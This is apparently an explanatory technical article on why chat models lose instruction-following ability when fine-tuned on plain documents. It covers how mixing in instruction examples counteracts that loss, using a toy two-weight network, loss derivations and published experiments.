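Company documents and news are closer to the product facts than to the invented people, because their subjects strongly predict what comes next, so we would expect the shift to persist. Researchers who train models on synthetic documents have also found a constant shift in the models' activations towards the documents' topic. A similar shift could also push a chat model away from its usual style of reply or from the end marker, but Palit and colleagues' experiments don't show this, because they only measured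 how well one pre-trained model recalled facts.

### Does the model run out of room?

In the two-weight example, the network forgot even though it had room for both answers. A network without enough room has to forget under any training method. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. That is 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters, and 2 to 4 gigabytes for one with 8 billion.

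Researchers used small models to test whether a network forgets more when earlier training has filled its capacity. One model had trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, and another on about 17,000. The researchers then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text the models had generated. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model could keep its English only by learning less Spanish. Under a strong penalty, the smallest and most heavily trained models failed to reach the target level of Spanish within 100 passes over the data.

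In another experiment, a small model trained on English and Spanish together from the start did not become good at both, whatever the mixture, so the order of training was not the cause. This is strong evidence that capacity limits how much a small model can learn without forgetting.

Limited capacity probably isn't the main reason why chat models stop following instructions. Marek and colleagues found that replay removed most of the forgetting in models of various sizes, and had a much larger effect than model size. If the models had had no spare capacity, replay could have protected old knowledge only by blocking new learning. Capacity may matter more for small assistants trained for a very long time, since Marek and colleagues note that some models have been trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

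### Is behaviour learned by reinforcement fragile?

Qwen3-8B learned much of its instruction following through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own outputs instead of giving it answers to copy. Thinking Machines suggested that this is why the model lost so much of it. If reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the network, later training on a large amount of text might easily disrupt what the model learned that way.

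In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after training with reinforcement learning or preference data. They found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, so some of these weights may have moved slightly.

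Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may do less damage to what a model already knows because it changes few of the weights. They did not test whether later training destroys what reinforcement learning has taught. The changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices rather than concentrated in one vulnerable place.

The size of a change to the weights doesn't determine whether it survives later training, because that training may alter the same weights or leave them alone. A direct test would take two models with the same IFEval score, one trained with supervised fine-tuning alone and the other with reinforcement learning as well, and train both on the same documents. Without such a test, the suggestion remains a conjecture. It can't be the whole explanation, because neural networks showed catastrophic forgetting long before anyone trained chat models with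 reinforcement learning.

### Sharp and flat solutions

An older explanation looks at the shape of the loss around the trained weights. In a sharp region, a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, while in a flat region it makes little difference. If a model has settled at a minimum of its chat loss, a small change $\Delta$ in the weights raises that loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

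where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature in each direction. Sharper curvature means more forgetting for the same amount of movement.

In *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) looked for this relationship between sharpness and forgetting in Llama 2 7B. They trained the model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then on one of two others. MMLU fell from 40.5% to 33.5% with the dataset more similar to Alpaca and to 23.3% with the less similar one. The average of their three sharpness measures rose from 74.6 to 76.1 and 78.5, respectively. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, and the difference between the datasets could have caused both the sharpness and the forgetting.

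The researchers also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method for finding weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Ordinary training on the more similar dataset lowered the model's average score over a range of tests from 51.9% to 45.2%, whereas the sharpness-aware version scored 52.2%. To keep the amount of computation equal, the sharpness-aware model made one pass over the new data and the ordinary model made two, so some of the benefit may have come from the shorter training.

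The results in the same work fit the capacity account poorly. On MMLU, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fell from 48.2% to 28.2% after ordinary training on that dataset, and the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 40.5% to 31.1%. The larger model started higher but also finished lower, so its higher starting score can't fully explain its larger drop.

Marek and colleagues' experiments, which trained models on English and then Spanish, fit the sharpness account better. Among models that predicted English equally well after pre-training, those pre-trained at a high learning rate forgot less English when trained on Spanish. Earlier research had linked high learning rates in pre-training to flatter solutions.

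Sharpness alone can't explain forgetting, because the direction of the weight change also matters. In the two-weight example, moving from $(1,0)$ to $(0,0)$ ruins the chat answer, but the longer move from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ doesn't harm it.

### Which explanations have causal evidence?

Experiments directly support three of the proposed mechanisms: the missing stop signal, the common shift and, in very small models, limited capacity. In each case, researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the expected effect. The function-vector experiments also provide causal evidence that an ability can survive without being triggered, although the recovery was partial. The evidence for sharpness is weaker because the intervention also changed the amount of training. The fragility of reinforcement-learned behaviour is still a conjecture.

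None of these causal experiments measured IFEval in a chat model trained on plain documents. The missing stop signal and the common shift are the most plausible causes of forgetting in that case, and they could easily act together. The gradient argument holds whichever contributes more, because a loss computed only on documents does not penalise a model for forgetting its chat behaviour.

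## How does mixing in instruction examples counteract the loss?

Mixing adds to the training loss the term that document training lacks. If $p$ is the weight given to instruction data, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{documents}} + p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{instructions}}$$

The first term is the next-token loss on the documents, and the second is the loss on the answers in the instruction examples. A weight change that makes the documents more probable but those answers less probable lowers the first term and raises the second. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) use the same formula for replaying pre-training text in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, and they interpret the second term as a regulariser, a penalty that limits how a model can change.

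The penalty has an exact meaning when the original model wrote the answers. Let $\pi$ be the original model's distribution over the next token and $q$ the distribution of the model in training. The average loss at that position is

$$-\sum_x \pi(x)\log q(x) = H(\pi) + D(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

where $H(\pi)$, the entropy, measures how uncertain the original model was. Training can't change the entropy, so it can lower this loss only by reducing the KL divergence from the original model. In the earlier example, the original model would stop with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.5. The average loss is 0.693, made up of 0.325 for entropy and 0.368 for drift.

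Marek and colleagues make the same argument for whole sequences. They add that training on sampled answers is noisier than penalising the divergence directly, because it treats each sampled token as the only right one. If a person or another model wrote the answers, that writer's distribution replaces $\pi$. Training still reinforces answering and stopping, but it pulls the model towards the writer's habits instead of its own.

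### The two-weight network with both kinds of data

In the two-weight example, the chat input $(1,1)$ should give 1, the document input $(1,0)$ should give 0, and training starts at $w=(1,0)$. With mixing, the loss and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1-p}{2}\,w_1^2 + \tfrac{p}{2}\,(w_1+w_2-1)^2$$

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \big((1-p)\,w_1 + p\,(w_1+w_2-1),\;\; p\,(w_1+w_2-1)\big)$$

The second component is zero only if $w_1+w_2=1$, and the first is then zero only if $w_1=0$. So for any $p$ between 0 and 1, the only solution is $(0,1)$, which gives the correct output for both inputs. Even a small amount of chat data rules out $(0,0)$, where training on documents alone ends.

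The value of $p$ still affects the route to the solution. At a learning rate of 0.5, the outputs develop as follows:

| Steps | Chat, $p=0$ | Chat, $p=0.1$ | Chat, $p=0.5$ | Document, $p=0.1$ | Document, $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

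With $p=0.1$, the chat answer falls to 0.24 in four steps and takes about 50 steps to return to 0.90. It dips because the chat answer is right at the start, so the instruction term's gradient is zero. The instruction term can correct the weights only after the document term has made the chat answer worse, and the correction is weak when $p$ is small.

If training stops after four steps, mixing seems to have nearly failed, although the same mixture would have reached the right answer with more training. A larger $p$ makes the dip shallower but also slows learning of the document. After four steps, the document output, which should be 0, is 0.49 with $p=0.5$ and 0.15 with $p=0.1$.

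Larger networks show a similar dip, which researchers call the stability gap. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) found severe forgetting within the first few steps on a new task, even with replay. The gradient from the old data was close to zero during those steps. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found the drop even when the network trained on all the old data together with the new. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) reports that scores on common-sense tasks fell and then recovered as the language model OpenLLaMA trained on medical text.

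Recovery is less certain in a language model than in the two-weight network. In a typical run by Bethune and colleagues, the loss on pre-training text rose throughout, though less with replay. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on several mixtures of company documents and chats, and the IFEval score fell during training with every mixture. It later levelled off and began to recover as the learning rate decayed, but it never returned to its starting value.

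*Replay on Demand* saves computation by replaying old examples only when they are needed. It scores each old example by how much its loss has risen since training began, so every old example starts at zero. It scores each new example by how far its loss exceeds that of a specialist model already trained on the new domain. The highest-scoring examples of either kind go into the next batch, so replay increases as forgetting appears. On legal text, this reduced forgetting by 43% compared with a fixed replay share of 10%, for the same amount of learning. The experiment replayed pre-training text, so it doesn't show whether the method works as well for chat behaviour. The method also requires the specialist model and an extra pass over the candidate examples at every step.

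### When the two tasks conflict

No mixture can satisfy two tasks that demand different outputs for the same input. Suppose the chat input were also $(1,0)$ but still had to give 1. The loss would be

$$\tfrac{1-p}{2}\,w_1^2 + \tfrac{p}{2}\,(w_1-1)^2$$

and its minimum is at $w_1=p$. With $p=0.3$ the network would output 0.3 for both, which is wrong for both. More training wouldn't help, and changing $p$ would only move the error from one task to the other.

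This conflict would arise in a language model if its instruction examples had no conversation format. The same question might be followed by an answer in a chat and by another question in a document. The model could not distinguish the two cases, so at best it could give each continuation a probability proportional to its weight in the mixture. The chat template's control tokens make the two inputs different, so the model can learn to answer the question in a chat and continue the text in a document.

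Some conflicts remain even with the right format. If an old answer names a company's former director and the new documents name the current one, the mixture trains the model to produce both names. A very small model may also lack the capacity to do well on both kinds of data, as in Marek and colleagues' experiments with English and Spanish.

### Building a mixture

The developer should first choose requests that cover the kinds of behaviour they want to keep, such as long answers, short answers, lists and structured output. The requests don't have to be about the subject of the documents. Each one needs a good answer, either from an existing dataset or from the model itself before document training. The developer should also set some requests aside for testing.

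Next, software puts the conversations into the model's own chat template and leaves the documents as plain text. TRL, a widely used training library, accepts both kinds of data. It automatically applies the template to any dataset of messages with roles, according to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* page.

The developer then decides which tokens count in the loss. Usually the software counts every token of a document but masks everything in a conversation except the assistant's tokens. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting for this masking, which works only if the chat template can mark the assistant's tokens. The developer should check that those tokens include the marker at the end of each answer, because if it is masked, the examples won't train the model to stop.

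Documents and conversations should alternate throughout training. A run that went through all the documents first and all the chats afterwards would be a repair, with nothing to oppose the forgetting while it happened. Bethune and colleagues fill each place in a batch at random, choosing an old example with probability $p$ and a new one otherwise. Marek and colleagues usually compute the two losses on separate batches and add them as

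$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

This is the mixture loss with $p=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, apart from an overall scale. In some experiments they used $\lambda=10$, which gives a $p$ of about 0.91. Their replay batches were by default a quarter the size of the others, so replay made up 20% of the sequences but 91% of the weight in the loss. For their speed comparison, they put both kinds of text in one batch and computed a single loss, which is simpler and faster.

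The learning rate has to be high enough for the model to learn the documents. Bethune and colleagues used one-thirtieth of the peak pre-training rate and found that this kept training stable for every model size and mixture they tried. Marek and colleagues found that replay makes higher rates safer. With replay, their small models could learn Spanish quickly at a high rate and still forget little English.

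Finally, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and tests each one on the new material and the old behaviour. The loss on held-out documents is not enough to decide when to stop. Bethune and colleagues stopped when that loss was lowest, and needed more steps to reach that point as the replay share grew. In the two-weight network, stopping based only on the document would end training while the chat answer was still poor. A single early IFEval score can also mislead, since it may come from the bottom of a temporary dip or the start of a lasting decline.

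### Why 30% of the examples can be 6% of the training signal

Suppose a mixture contains 700 documents of 2,000 tokens and 300 chats whose answers have 300 tokens each. Chats are 30% of the examples. The documents contribute 1,400,000 tokens to the loss, however, and the chats only 90,000. The instruction share by tokens is therefore

$$\frac{90{,}000}{1{,}400{,}000 + 90{,}000} \approx 6\%$$

To bring it up to 30%, the developer would need 600,000 answer tokens, or 2,000 chats. Chats would then be 74% of the examples.

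The value of $p$ depends on how the software averages the loss. If it averages over all the tokens that count toward the loss, $p$ is about 0.06 in the original mixture. If it averages within each example and then across examples, $p$ is 0.3, because a short answer counts as much as a long document. Both methods give the same $p$ in Bethune and colleagues' experiments, since all their sequences were 1,024 tokens long and every token counted.

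### Why unrelated examples protect behaviour in general

A company that wants its assistant to answer questions about travel expenses can use replay examples about cooking or poetry. In the two-weight network, training on one chat raises $w_2$, which also helps the network answer any other chat. In a language model, conversations share much more, including the control tokens, the switch from request to answer and the need to stop.

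Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found a mechanism that may make the control tokens especially vulnerable. A language model scores each possible next token using a vector for that token, called its output embedding. The gradient that lowers the score of a token missing from the new text may be tiny, but Adam, a standard optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. A gradient of 0.00001 that keeps the same sign therefore moves a weight almost as far as a steady gradient of 0.1. Training on the middle of a news story could thus affect the end marker considerably, even though the marker's probability there is close to zero.

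Han and colleagues trained models on Korean text and measured how much worse they became at predicting English and code. In five of their six settings, freezing the parts of the output embeddings with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. Freezing matters less for ordinary words if the new documents are in English, because most of the vocabulary keeps appearing. When Han and colleagues trained on English instructions instead, freezing the output embeddings prevented little of the forgetting.

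Plain documents in any language lack the control tokens. Every instruction example, whatever its subject, ends with the end marker as the correct next token, so training on it raises the marker's score. Han and colleagues didn't test control tokens, so this explanation is an inference from their results.

Mixing in instruction examples may also help because of the common shift that Palit and colleagues describe. If document training moves many old answers in the same direction, correcting a few of them should move the others back. Palit and colleagues didn't test this with replay, but they cite experiments from the 1980s and 1990s in which training small networks on unrelated associations restored forgotten ones. Similarly, when Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight instruction tasks in turn, its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero and then rebounded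 during training on other tasks.

The examples protect a behaviour only to the extent that they have something in common with it. Correcting one fact would do little to stop the slow erosion that Palit and colleagues found in each of the others. Wang and colleagues tested coverage with invented biographies, replaying either one text about every person or two texts about half of the people. The amount of replay was about the same, but the models forgot less when the replay covered everyone. Cooking questions may therefore keep a model answering and stopping properly without preserving its knowledge of chemistry or its ability to produce valid JSON.

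### How full replay can fail

Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) proved in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* that a network can forget an old task even if it keeps training on all the old data. Their network learns a series of yes-or-no classification tasks, and at each stage it trains on the data from every task so far. Each input consists of random noise and a signal that indicates the answer.

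Whether the network keeps task $k$ after learning $m$ tasks depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j^3 A_{jk}}{(\sigma\sqrt{d})^3}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the strength of the signal in task $j$, $A_{jk}$ is the overlap between the signals of tasks $j$ and $k$, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The network keeps task $k$ if the ratio is large enough, and the required ratio grows with the number of tasks. In a range of lower ratios, the network's error rate on new examples of task $k$ rises from almost zero to almost one half, which is no better than guessing.

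The cause is that the network can fit each replayed example by memorising its noise instead of learning the signal, which doesn't help with examples it hasn't seen. In a simulation with three weak and almost unrelated tasks, the network learned the first task and then lost it despite full replay. When the signals overlapped more, the later tasks reinforced the first and reduced forgetting. The theory also shows that later tasks can enable the network to learn a task it failed to learn at first, and that it helps to train early on the tasks with strong signals.

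The proof's assumptions differ greatly from how chat models are trained. The network has two layers and a cubic activation function, and it starts from random weights instead of pre-trained ones. All tasks have the same number of examples, and the noise is perpendicular to every signal. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to estimate how likely replay is to fail in a language model with billions of weights.

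The two-weight network is too simple to show one risk. A large model that sees the same few hundred instruction chats in the mixture many times could memorise their answers while getting worse at other requests. The loss on those chats would keep falling, so only a test on requests outside the mixture would reveal the problem.

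## How well does mixing preserve behaviour in experiments?

In the most direct test so far, mixing prevented most of the loss of instruction following. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents alone and on several mixtures of those documents with chats. The chats paired requests from Tulu 3 with Qwen3-8B's own answers. Thinking Machines then tested each model on questions about the documents and on instruction following, using IFEval.

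| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chats | 36% | 79% |

Training on documents alone lowered the model's IFEval score by 40 points, while training on the mixture lowered it by 6, so mixing prevented 85% of the loss. The mixed model also learned less about the company, gaining 18 points instead of 25. Thinking Machines doesn't say whether the 30% is a share of examples or of tokens.

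If all the runs were equally long, the mixed model saw fewer documents as well as more chats, and either could have helped its IFEval score. But seeing fewer documents probably explains little of the difference. When Jindal and colleagues trained Llama 3 on news, half of the articles caused two-thirds of the eventual loss on IFEval. Cutting the documents by 30% should therefore prevent much less of the loss than the 85% that mixing prevented.

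### Why no mixture kept the original score

Thinking Machines also varied the proportions of documents and chats. The model learned more about the company as the share of documents rose. It kept most of its instruction following when chats made up at least 30% of the mix, but no proportion preserved all of it. Even training on chats alone lowered the IFEval score.

That is surprising, because the model had written the answers in those chats itself. Thinking Machines checked the effect on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, by training it on its own answers to Tulu 3 requests. Every practical learning rate lowered its IFEval score.

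The likely cause is noise. Suppose that at some point in a reply the model stops with probability 0.9 and continues with probability 0.1. If the sampled answer stops there, the gradient for the end marker's score is $0.9-1=-0.1$, and training raises the score slightly. If the sampled answer continues, the gradient is 0.9, and training lowers the score a lot. On average the two effects cancel:

$$0.9\times(-0.1) + 0.1\times 0.9 = 0$$

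But training works on small batches of answers, and in any one batch they rarely cancel exactly. *InstructReplay* gives a general formula for the expected squared length of the gradient over all the possible next tokens, when the model still has its original distribution $\pi$:

$$1-\sum_x \pi(x)^2$$

In this example it is $1-(0.81+0.01)=0.18$. It would be zero only if the model gave the next token a probability of 1, so almost every token in a sampled answer changes the weights a little. After the first few updates, the model being trained differs from the one that generated the answers. Thinking Machines suggests that errors then build up over a long reply, as they do when a model is trained on answers from another source.

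Once the model has drifted, training on the chats pulls it back somewhat, because the average gradient on its old answers points towards the original distribution. We would therefore expect the weights to fluctuate around the original solution, and to stay closer to it at a lower learning rate. That fits the slight recovery in IFEval that Thinking Machines saw as the learning rate decayed.

If this is right, a developer can't remove the last few points of loss by adding more chats, because the chats cause some of that loss. Thinking Machines recovered most of the remaining loss with a separate stage of on-policy distillation, which brought the mixed model to 83%.

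If the scores are at the prompt level, the difference between 85% and 79% has a standard error of about 2.3 points due to the choice of IFEval's 541 prompts. The 34-point benefit of mixing is far too large to be explained by that choice, and the remaining 6-point loss is probably real too. But Thinking Machines doesn't report repeated training runs, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs. The test also covers only one model and one measure of behaviour, and nobody outside the company can repeat it on the same documents.

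### A test with Basque text and human judges

Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model on a public corpus of 4.3 million Basque documents, or about 3.5 billion tokens. They trained one version on the documents alone and others on the documents plus instruction data in English, Basque or both.

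The chat model itself generated the English instruction data. The researchers gave it a system message and the marker that opens a user's turn, so it wrote a request and then an answer. They used a million of these conversations, which made up about 19% of the examples in the English mixture but only 9% of the tokens. For the Basque data, they translated the conversations with a base model they had trained on Basque.

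They then asked Basque speakers to write requests and choose between the answers of two models. About 1,680 people took part and gave 12,890 judgements. The researchers turned these into a score $s$ for each model with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer model $i$ to model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)/400}}$$

Adding instruction data in either language had a noticeable but modest benefit, raising the score by nearly 100 points. By this formula, people would choose the mixed model over the documents-only model about 56% of the time. (Chess ratings use powers of ten instead of $e$, which would make it 64%.)

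The average score on Basque benchmarks rose only slightly. Almost all of these benchmarks were multiple-choice tests with solved examples in the prompt, so they could miss a decline in the quality of written answers, as MMLU did for Jindal and colleagues' Llama 3 model.

In this experiment, Sainz and colleagues kept all the documents and added the instruction data to them, which avoids one weakness of the company test. But a benefit in Basque doesn't necessarily show that the model kept its old behaviour, because the original chat model wrote poor Basque. It scored only 722, compared with 1,038 for the version trained on Basque documents and English instructions. Some of the benefit of the Basque instructions could therefore be new learning. The English instructions taught the model no Basque, so their benefit more likely came from preserving its existing behaviour as an assistant.

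Training the chat model on Basque lowered its scores on the English and Spanish tests. The version with English instructions mixed in had the smallest drop on both.

Mixing seemed to preserve safety less well. Sainz and colleagues wrote 50 requests, some unsafe and some that only looked unsafe, and had three people assess the answers. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on Basque documents and English instructions gave unsafe answers to 16% of the unsafe requests in English, up from 4% for the original model. In Basque the rate rose from 8% to 24%, although the researchers note that the original model had trouble understanding Basque and often gave incoherent, harmless answers.

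These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that the test used only 25 unsafe requests. If so, the English result is a rise from one unsafe answer to four. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the rates fell in both languages. The researchers did not run this test on the documents-only model, so mixing may have prevented a larger decline in safety or made no difference. Their instruction data covered general questions, code, mathematics, arithmetic and translation, and probably included few refusals.

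### Training on short questions and answers

*InstructReplay* repeated its experiment more than either of these tests did, training three small chat models on short questions and answers about two subjects, energy engineering and biomedicine. In one version, the researchers mixed in the original model's answers to 9,600 general requests and trained on the tokens of those answers in the ordinary way. The table gives the average change in points over the six combinations of model and subject.

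| Test | New data only | With the model's own general answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −44.9 | −4.0 |
| MATH-500 | −28.0 | −0.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −36.0 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval+ | −30.5 | −5.7 |
| MMLU | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Mixing prevented about 91% of the loss on IFEval. It also prevented nearly all of the loss on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval+, which tests whether the programs a model writes work. It did not reduce the small loss on MMLU.

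Another version of replay trained the model to match the original model's full probabilities at each token of the saved answers. It did slightly better on IFEval, losing 2.6 points. One prompt asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote. After ordinary training, a model replied with "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." After training with this version of replay, it wrote a 195-word letter in lowercase.

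Averaged over the five tests, the second version lost less than 4.7 points in each of the six settings, whereas training on the new data alone lost 28 points on average. The researchers also trained this version and two other methods three times each, and this version had the highest mean combined score for learning and retention in every setting.

But these conditions favoured replay. Every training step used 32 new examples and 32 replayed general chats, so half the examples were instruction data if we count only the replayed chats. The new answers were so short that the replayed ones supplied roughly 90% of the answer tokens, though the researchers gave them only a fifth of the weight in the loss. The main damage was also terse replies, which the much longer replayed answers could easily counteract.

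The general requests covered instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation, which are close to the abilities tested. The researchers chose the requests without looking at test scores and found none that matched test questions. The results show how well replay preserves the abilities it rehearses, but they still give little evidence about others.

Replay can also make forgetting worse. Marek and colleagues trained a small Llama 3.2 chat model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They couldn't get Llama's pre-training text, so they replayed text from OLMo 3's collection. With the usual next-token loss on this text, the model's scores on three tests of science and general knowledge fell further than with no replay. When the researchers penalised the KL divergence from the original model on the same text, they prevented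 almost all of the drop.

Their explanation is that the next-token loss made the model learn another new kind of text, while the penalty only required its predictions to stay the same. They replayed web text and did not test behaviour, so the result doesn't apply directly to instruction data. But it is a good reason to doubt that any broad collection of general examples will protect a model.

### Half general data, and still some forgetting

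The main sceptical evidence comes from *CapTrack*, in which Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) looked for changes across a much wider range of behaviour. They trained seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters, for one pass over 60,000 pairs of requests and answers. Half of the pairs were legal or medical, and the other half covered general knowledge, code, reasoning, news and ordinary chat.

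The researchers sorted the abilities they tested into three groups:

- "CAN" covers what a model can do with an ideal prompt, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- "WILL" covers what it does by default, such as whether it answers, how much it includes and how long its replies are.
- "HOW" covers how reliably it carries out a request, including instructions, output formats, use of tools and consistency across a conversation.

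They built the tests from 28 existing benchmarks and used a language model as the judge for 14 of their 52 measures. The results are changes relative to the original model, so a fall from 80 to 72 counts as −10%. After training on the half-legal mixture, the changes averaged over each model family included these:

| Measure | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.1% | −2.9% |
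| Coverage of the expected content | −14.1% | −0.9% | −18.5% |
| Verbosity | −35.8% | −3.4% | −39.3% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −6.9% | −46.5% |

The instruction-following measure combines IFEval with FollowBench, which also tests whether replies meet a set of requirements. Qwen models changed little on any of the four measures, while Llama and Gemma models wrote much shorter and plainer answers. Model size made no consistent difference.

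These percentages can exaggerate differences between model families. A loss of 5 points is 5.6% for a model that started at 90 and 10% for one that started at 50. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that this makes models with high starting scores look more stable. The families also had different, partly undisclosed training before the experiment, so we can't tell what made the Qwen models more robust.

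Behaviour changed even when half the mixture was general data, but these figures alone don't show whether the general half helped. To test this, Thede and colleagues removed the general examples from the legal mixture for the medium-sized models (8 to 14 billion parameters), keeping the overall training budget fixed. General data reduced forgetting for some abilities and models and increased it for others, particularly in the default-behaviour and execution groups.

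They also replaced the whole legal mixture with the same amount of data from Tulu 3, to test whether the legal material was the cause. Again there was no consistent advantage. With Tulu 3, the models lost slightly more in mathematics and reasoning, followed instructions slightly less well, refused unsafe requests less reliably and added more unsupported material. But they handled rephrased questions better, left out less of the expected content and kept to output formats better.

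These comparisons average over instruction tuning, preference training and the two in sequence, so they don't isolate the effect of adding general examples to instruction tuning. The researchers also report the results separately, and these vary between models and methods too. They conclude that changing the data doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. Merging the trained model with the original, or using LoRA, reduced forgetting but also reduced the legal gains.

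### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Thede and colleagues trained their models on conversations, each with a request, an answer and an end marker, even when they removed the general half of the data. When Thinking Machines removed the chats, only plain documents remained. Thede and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of instruction data, while Thinking Machines compared some instruction data with none.

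Even a narrow legal answer in the chat format gives a model practice in recognising a request and ending its answer, which plain documents don't. General examples therefore have more to add to documents than to legal answers, so we can't use the results of mixing them with legal answers to estimate how much they would add to documents.

The format can't be the whole explanation, because *InstructReplay* also used new data in the chat format and replay made an enormous difference there. The amount of damage probably matters too. *InstructReplay* trained its models on very short answers at a learning rate of 0.00001, while Thede and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.000001 and more varied tasks, such as summaries and legal analysis. Their training generally changed the models less. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, the scores of five of the seven models changed by less than 2% after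 instruction tuning. When training does little damage, there is little for replay to prevent, and its side effects are easier to see.

Those side effects may depend on who wrote the general answers. Thede and colleagues took them from public datasets, so training could have shifted the models towards other writers' habits. Thinking Machines used answers generated by the model itself.

Mixed training left a moderate loss in both cases, and the cases differ in how much the models lost without mixing. On the scale that Thede and colleagues use, Qwen3-8B lost 47% of its IFEval score after training on documents alone and 7% after training on the mixture. The 7% falls between the 2.1% and 13.5% that their model families lost on instruction following.

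The legal and medical results are evidence against the broad claim that adding general instruction data from any source will keep all of a model's behaviour intact. They don't refute the narrower claim that chats protect a model trained on documents.

### What one benchmark misses

After Thede and colleagues trained the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, its scores rose by 0.7% on IFEval and 0.4% on MMLU-Pro. A developer who ran only those two tests would have found no forgetting, but the model's performance across languages fell by 16.4% and its verbosity fell by 4.3%. The language tests consisted of school mathematics problems and reading questions in languages such as Swahili, Thai and Arabic.

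Thinking Machines measured old behaviour only with IFEval, so it could have missed similar losses in its mixed model. A model may also follow fewer of IFEval's artificial instructions and still serve its users well.

Some changes in behaviour are not clearly losses. Thede and colleagues tested how models handle unclear requests by cutting the last 100 tokens from long prompts that ended with a question. A helpful assistant would point out that the question was missing or ask what the user wanted. After training on the legal mixture, Llama models scored 17.5% lower on this test and Gemma models 54.9% lower, because they refused more often. Extra caution and shorter answers might be welcome in a legal product, and the researchers leave that judgement to whoever uses the model.

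Training also made models worse at keeping track of a conversation, which is harder to see as a benefit. In another test, a judge checked whether a model's second answer respected the instructions and commitments from the first exchange. Llama models scored 16.6% lower after training and Gemma models 10.2% lower. IFEval can't detect this kind of failure because each of its prompts is a single request.

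Mixing in single exchanges may not preserve a model's ability to follow instructions from earlier in a conversation, since the model never practises doing so. In *InstructReplay*, only 25 of the 9,600 replayed requests included earlier replies from the assistant, and none of the five tests involved a longer conversation.

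## How large a share of instruction data is needed?

Published recommendations for the replay share range from 1% of the training mixture to half or more, mainly because researchers replayed different material and measured different things. The 1% figure comes from replaying web text to base models and measuring how well they still predict web text. The most direct evidence on chat behaviour is Thinking Machines' experiment with company documents, in which Qwen3-8B kept most of its instruction-following ability when chats made up at least 30% of the mixture.

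### Where the 1% figure comes from

Bethune and colleagues pre-trained five GPT-2-style base models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on a public collection of web text. They then trained copies on plain text from 12 domains, including arXiv papers, computer code, Enron emails and Wikipedia. They used five amounts of new text, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and five shares of replayed web text, from 0% to 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs.

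They used the loss on web text as their measure of forgetting, and took it at the point where each model best predicted unseen text from the new domain. One formula fitted the results:

$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

- $L_{\text{before}}$ and $L_{\text{after}}$ are the losses on web text before and after the new training.
- $N$ is the number of parameters in the model.
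- $D$ is the number of distinct tokens of new text, not counting repeats.
- $p$ is the replay share, so 1% is 0.01.
- $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ are positive constants, which the researchers fitted separately for each domain.

Training on more new text causes more forgetting, because the model takes more steps to reach its best point and drifts further. Larger models forget less. In the formula, replay has the same effect as making the model larger, because it multiplies the parameter count $N$ by $1+Bp$. Bethune and colleagues interpret this as the model dividing its capacity. A fraction $p$ of the parameters goes to the old text, and these are $B$ times more efficient there because the model's features already suit that text.

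### A worked example

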